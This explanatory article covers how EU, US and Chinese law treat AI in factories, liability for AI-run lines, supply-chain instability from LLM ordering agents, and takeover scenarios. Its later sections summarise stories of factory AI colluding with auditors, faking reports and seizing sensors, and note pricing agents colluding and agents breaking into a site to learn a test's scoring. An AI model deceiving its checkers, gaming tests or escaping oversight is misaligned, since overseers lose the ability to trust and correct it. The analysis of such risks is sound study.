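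The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the change, illustrate the distinction with two home heating systems that are both meant to save energy but differ in what happens when they fail. An AI that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a mistake only makes the house cold or the bill higher. An AI that improves combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide.

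The agent that plans orders for the hypothetical pump factory is more like the heating schedule. If it chooses the wrong day, an order arrives late, and the Commission doesn't count purely financial loss as danger. The classification could change if a second agent turned the plan into a program for the assembly cell, including the rules that keep the lift away from people. Presenting the two agents as separate products wouldn't help the company, because the draft guidelines require companies to assess connected AI systems as a whole, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

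A scheduling agent can also be high-risk under the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes allocating work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the agent gave the difficult shifts to workers it rated as fast, the full requirements would apply from 2 December 2027, including the duty to assign competent people to oversee it. The same factory might have no such duty for an AI that controls its robots.

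The optimiser that runs the invented resin reactor close to its temperature limit is a harder case. Its purpose is to increase output, but if it failed and overheated the reactor, the vessel could burst, which makes it look like the gas appliance. The company could answer that a separate safety system would shut off the feed first, and the Commission's example does depend on how the whole product is designed. But the Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and this optimiser made accidents ten times as likely even with the safety system working as before.

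However, the optimiser did so without malfunctioning, and the legal test is about what happens when an AI fails. The European Commission counts "incorrect outputs" as failures, but a slightly higher temperature was correct by the only measure the optimiser had. The optimiser would probably still qualify as a safety component, because it could also break down in the ordinary sense. But the company might then study only breakdowns and never check how the AI affects the accident rate when it is working normally.

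A safety component is high-risk only if the product also meets the second condition, and many factory machines don't. The Machinery Regulation's list of products for special assessment includes certain saws, presses and moulding machines that workers load by hand, but not robot arms or ovens in general. So an optimiser that sets the speed of an ordinary robot could fall outside the high-risk class even if a mistake might injure someone, though the same kind of optimiser on a hand-loaded moulding machine might be included. According to the British memorandum, relatively few machines are likely to qualify at present.

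The resin reactor would probably come under a different law, because its vessel is pressure equipment. The AI Act still applies directly to pressure equipment. If the vessel is of a type that needs independent assessment, the optimiser would have to meet the Act's own requirements from 2 August 2028, and the plant would have to assign competent people to oversee it. However, a supplier that first sold that model of optimiser before the deadline could keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it changed the design significantly.

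All these answers are provisional. The Commission notes in a companion part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### Is there a gap until 2028?

Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The confederation argues that the 2026 law took AI safety components in machinery out of a clear set of binding rules and left them to be covered by rules that nobody has written yet. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards can't add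 protections that the law doesn't contain. The confederation also argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

The legislators explain in the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that applying two laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that the Commission has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They chose the 2028 deadline to avoid a legal gap. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them. It adds that the existing health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full.

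The unions' case on timing is weaker than it looks. The AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply to machinery when lawmakers moved it. The law that moved machinery also postponed those requirements to 2 August 2028 for the products that were not moved, such as lifts and pressure equipment. A forklift maker would therefore have had no AI Act requirements to meet in 2027 even if lawmakers had left machinery where it was.

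The forklift example also seems to be covered, because braking to avoid hitting someone is a safety function under the present definition. The unions worry that lawmakers might narrow that definition further. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to record data on the safety decisions their software makes, and to keep it for a year. But the record's only stated purpose is to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it. The driver and the safety representative in the story would have no right to see it under this rule.

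The unions have a stronger case about what happens next. If machinery had stayed under the AI Act, the requirements would have taken effect automatically on the set date. Now the Commission has to write them, and the European Parliament or the governments of the member states can block the text. If the Commission is late, no substitute requirements take effect. The word "relevant" in Article 3 also lets the Commission decide which parts of the AI Act suit machinery. The technical standards meant to fill the gap are also late, which was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the requirements.

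### The United States and China

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and OSHA, its workplace regulator, has no specific standard for robots. Employers instead have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty covers AI-run robots as well as other machines. But a danger that appears only when a new kind of controller runs a plant in an unusual way may not count as recognised, at least until it has hurt someone or experts have written about it.

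OSHA's lockout rule is much more specific. When workers service a machine that could start unexpectedly, the employer must have a procedure for isolating it from its energy sources, train the workers and inspect the procedure at least once a year. Push buttons and other devices that act through the control circuit don't count as isolating the energy. Small, routine jobs during normal production are exempt, but only if other measures protect the worker effectively.

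A third OSHA rule applies to plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. They need a written procedure for managing changes to their equipment, technology and operating methods, and they have to consider the effects on safety before making a change. Replacing an operator with a learned controller would normally count as a change, but the setpoints the controller then chooses every few minutes would not, as long as they stayed within limits the plant had already approved.

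American industry has a voluntary standard for robots, based on the international standard ISO 10218. OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard, so a company that ignores the standard takes a legal risk as well as a physical one.

China's best-known policy in this area, the "AI plus manufacturing" plan, mainly promotes the use of industrial AI models and agents in factories. The industry ministry and other government bodies published it in January 2026. Chinese organisations are also developing ways to test industrial agents. Tests could give buyers better evidence than a launch presentation does, but they do not create a legal duty to supervise an agent once it is running. That duty has to come from general law. China's Work Safety Law makes the head of a company the first person responsible for safety there, whether people or software run the machines.

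An American or Chinese factory can therefore install an AI optimiser without first working out whether it is high-risk. The European rules make companies consider how the AI could fail before they sell it, but the definitions are complicated and the standards are late. The American rules are simpler, and the lockout rule would have applied to several of the deaths described earlier that did not involve AI. No one has yet compared accident rates for AI-run machines under the different systems, so it is too early to say which protects workers better.

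### Who answers for a failure?

An AI-run production line usually involves several companies, and the law can hold more than one of them responsible. The table lists the main possibilities under EU law, with invented examples.

| Company | When it may have to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine maker | The machine was unsafe as designed | The AI can delay a robot's stop command |
| Integrator, which joins machines into a line | It missed a danger between the machines | One robot can reach into an area where another is under repair |
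| AI supplier | Its software was defective | A safety camera doesn't recognise a crouching person |
| Factory owner | It changed a machine, failed to protect its workers or sold a faulty product | It retrains a robot to move faster and leaves the sensors where they were |

Under the Machinery Regulation, machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as one machine. Whoever builds that whole, such as an integrator, has a manufacturer's duties for it. A factory that assembles a line for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

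A factory can also become a manufacturer unintentionally, by making a "substantial modification" to a machine. This is a physical or digital change that the original maker didn't plan for, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires significant new protection. Suppose a factory retrains the AI on its robot, and the arm then moves twice as fast. The robot has to begin stopping when people are further away, so the factory has to add sensors and alter the safety controls. If the maker hadn't foreseen the change, the factory has to assess the robot again and declare that it complies. It wouldn't have to do so if the retraining only saved electricity.

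The AI supplier may have the fewest duties. If it sells software that performs a safety function, machinery law treats it as a manufacturer. If it sells an optimiser for a machine outside the high-risk class, machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk requirements impose few duties on it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give the company that builds the AI into its product. The Commission does not have to carry that duty over into machinery law, so a robot maker will have to negotiate for such an agreement.

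Compensation for injuries is governed by separate laws from compliance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, and a court may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for them to prove one. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents injured workers from suing their employer for negligence, so they or their families sue the machine's maker instead, as happened to Litton and Prodomax.

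The person supervising the AI is rarely held liable. Under the 1989 directive, a worker's mistakes don't release the employer from responsibility, although individuals can be prosecuted under national criminal law after a serious accident. An operator who hesitates to stop an AI generally faces more risk of angering a manager than of being taken to court.

Liability for faulty products is simpler. If a housing from the hypothetical gluing line breaks and injures a customer, the factory is liable as the manufacturer, even though an AI chose the oven temperature. The directive doesn't cover the factory's own business losses, so the factory would rely mainly on its contract with the AI supplier to recover the cost of the weak joints. The supplier could point out that its software met the objective the factory's engineers had chosen. Unless the contract also covered the strength of the joints,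 the factory would probably bear the loss.

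## What if whole supply chains were run by AI?

Operators, safety systems and machinery law mostly deal with one factory at a time. A supply chain contains many companies, and usually nobody supervises all of them together. Even if each factory is well run, their combined actions can lead to a result that none of the companies wanted.

### Sensible orders, bad result

Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and shop sales of Pampers vary only moderately. But managers at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, found that distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders to suppliers varied more still. They called this the bullwhip effect (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*).

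Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a pump factory each keep two weeks' worth of stock and expect next week's demand to equal this week's. Customers used to buy 100 pumps a week and now buy 110. The shop's stock falls from 200 to 90, and the shop now wants 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler sees demand jump from 100 to 130 and follows the same rule, as does the factory when it orders parts. The table assumes that deliveries arrive at once.

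| | Before | Week of the rise | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Factory orders parts for | 100 | 370 | 0 |

A 10% rise in sales becomes a 270% rise in the factory's orders for parts, and a week later the factory orders none. Each manager could defend these orders. If the wholesaler and the factory had set their stock targets from customers' purchases, the three orders in the week of the rise would have been 130, 150 and 170.

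Lee and colleagues identify three other causes: ordering in large batches, stocking up during discounts, and exaggerating orders during a shortage. When Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular printer, resellers ordered more than they needed and cancelled once supplies recovered, which cost the company millions of dollars. Among 4,689 listed US companies between 1974 and 2008, about two-thirds had purchases that varied more than their sales.

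Experiments have shown that people also make the bullwhip effect worse by forgetting about goods they have ordered but not yet received. Better decision-makers could correct that mistake. But Lee and colleagues argue that the effect arises even when everyone behaves rationally, so companies have to change what information they share and how they order. If so, giving each company a cleverer AI won't be enough to prevent the effect.

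### When AI places the orders

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. In the best arrangement, total costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs.

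The results were much less reliable than that average suggests. One model's costs averaged 1,585 over 30 identical games but reached 2,847 in the worst. Orders varied little from game to game at the retailer but much more towards the factory, and the variation grew as the games went on. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models' own decisions must have caused it. Asking the model 100 times and using its most common answer didn't help.

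Training one shared model on the experience of all four companies lowered the average cost to 952 and the worst to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on its own costs reduced the swings only slightly, and extreme orders continued. This second method is closer to an ordinary supply chain, because separate companies rarely see one another's costs.

Companies could get a shared model by buying from the same supplier, but the Gradient Institute, an AI research organisation, warns that similar agents can all fail in the same situation. It also warns that a supervisor may assume the agents are right because they agree.

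*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found the bullwhip effect in a similar game with three newer small models. The variance of orders at the far end of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A textbook ordering rule also amplified the variance, by 41 to 120 times, so the effect isn't unique to AI. In every game, though, customers received at least 94% of what they ordered, so a supervisor who watched only customer deliveries would have missed most of the problem.

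This was a small pilot, and replaying a game with the same demand changed some results by as much as 17-fold. The models rarely broke the rules, and keyword searches of their messages found no proposals for secret payments, but the models knew that the game recorded violations. Amar also cites experiments in which AI pricing agents learned to collude. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents reduced the bullwhip effect by negotiating. Communication between companies' agents could therefore harm or help customers.

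Much simpler software has already caused a pricing failure between real companies. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price for a textbook about flies based on the other's. One charged slightly less than the other, which charged 1.27 times as much as the first. Every round raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy was listed at more than $23 million. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept a fixed price.

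### The production web

The bullwhip effect wastes money, but people can see the full warehouses and respond. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines an economy in which people can no longer do this.

The story begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. It also proves able to manage their staff directly, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies need nothing from outside the group, which Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies.

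Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but no person chose its exact objective. That objective came from training, which reinforced whatever worked in the early years. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need for audits. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

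Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer. Strict countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch argues that fixing or closing one company wouldn't help, because competition would push another into its place.

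The story assumes that AI can do nearly all management and physical work, that competition punishes any company that slows down, that governments can't coordinate, and that the companies' objectives have drifted from what their owners want. The last assumption matters a great deal, because a fully automated company whose AI did serve its shareholders could compete just as well and pay its profits to people, who could spend them on protecting their water.

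So the companies in Critch's scenario aren't really well supervised, because each has lost control of its own AI. Obedient AI could still cause serious harm when the damage falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution. Governments have long dealt with that problem, with some success.

### Good results that nobody can judge

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how companies might lose control while every report looks good. In the story, AI designs and runs factories that people don't understand well enough to judge directly, so they go by results, such as whether products sell and shareholders get paid.

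Some early results are fake. One factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter with no matching revenue. People sensibly respond by penalising any fraud they discover later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. These measures work, but they train the AI to prevent reports of problems. As long as people understand the factories, this is nearly the same as training it to prevent the problems themselves.

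Later, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and machines also build the sensors. People can't tell whether a factory makes ordinary goods or weapons without asking another AI. In the end, the machines take over the sensors, and the reports stay perfect. The camera that approved weak glue joints had a similar flaw, but a laboratory could still pull a joint apart to test it.

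People who install AI today often have to understand the work it will do. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI may take over the job of installing AI as well.

Christiano did not present the story as the most likely future. It assumes that alignment is harder, and that society handles AI more competently, than he expected. It also assumes that AI trained on results can plan far ahead, and that companies must use it to stay competitive. The change takes about three years, and he thought a much slower one would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

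### How fast could automated industry grow?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how fast AI could expand industrial production. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots.

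The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated industry could initially double its robots in about a year. One of their methods starts from US manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this. They also suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but this estimate is much more speculative because it relies partly on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

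*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using government tables of what 402 US industries buy from one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account, explains that this is the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests all its output. If it reinvested half, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy would also need several years for its first doubling, because it has few suitable robots. Electricity generation alone would take about four years to double.

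Both estimates assume AI that can do the cognitive work people do and control robots equally well. They show how fast such an industry might grow, but not how likely anyone is to build it. Today's robots are far from that capable, since even successful factory trials cover only a few tasks.

If the estimates are right, supervision would quickly fall behind production. Suppose production doubled every year while the number of trained supervisors grew by 5% a year. After five years, each supervisor would be responsible for 25 times as much production.

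### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose influence even if every AI followed its instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and spending. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less say in what factories make. Strikes would lose their force, and governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to citizens.

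Kulveit and colleagues write that people might either grow richer while deciding less and less, or become unable to afford land, energy and other necessities. Noticing the problem might not be enough to stop it, they argue, because companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that counteracts it, such as protest and political conflict. This is fair, because workers may strike over expected job losses long before AI can replace them. Such resistance would make the change less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but people could still lose their influence.

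### What pushes back

Competition rewards companies for removing approval steps that cost buyers more than they save. Suppose a stopped production line loses €5,000 an hour, and a supplier's engineer takes three hours to approve an urgent part. The approval costs the buyer €15,000. If it prevents a €1 million accident in 2% of orders, it saves €20,000 on average, so a sensible buyer will wait. But if half the cost of an accident falls on the factory's neighbours, the approval saves the buyer only €10,000, and the buyer will prefer a supplier that skips it.

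Customers are therefore likely to defend only the checks that protect them. Liability law and insurance can help protect other people by charging a company for harm to its neighbours. This works best for accidents traceable to one company, and worst for harm that builds up across hundreds of them.

Regulators have more power than they do in Critch's story, because a country can refuse imported goods as well as factories. The European Union's machinery rules, for instance, cover imported machines. Binder doubts that restraint would last, since any country that allowed full automation would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This is a serious argument if growth is as fast as Binder calculates, but slow growth would make it much weaker.

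Physical bottlenecks give people time. Davidson and Hadshar say a new factory currently takes one to two years to build, and they acknowledge that a single type of equipment that is hard to expand could slow everything else. But a shortage of chips or power stations only delays the problem unless people use the time to improve supervision.

### What would an early sign look like?

The stories are specific enough to suggest what to look for.

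| Possible sign | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| AI agents' orders swing although customer demand is steady | Yes, in simulations |
| AI pricing agents learn to collude | Yes, in experiments |
| An AI deceives the people or systems that check its results | Not in a known factory case, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored |
| Companies drop human approval because rivals are faster | The incentive exists, but there is no well-documented factory case |
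| Automated companies trade mainly with one another | No; the known AI-run plants still belong to ordinary supply chains |

The simulations support the narrow claim that AI agents can make a supply chain unstable even when each has a reasonable goal. They don't show that such a chain would escape human control, which is the much larger step in Critch's and Christiano's stories.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. Official statistics don't normally report these figures, so a gradual change could go unnoticed for some time. A company could more easily measure how much its orders vary relative to its sales, before and after it lets an AI do the purchasing. If its suppliers shared the same figures, they could all see whether swings in orders grew along the chain.
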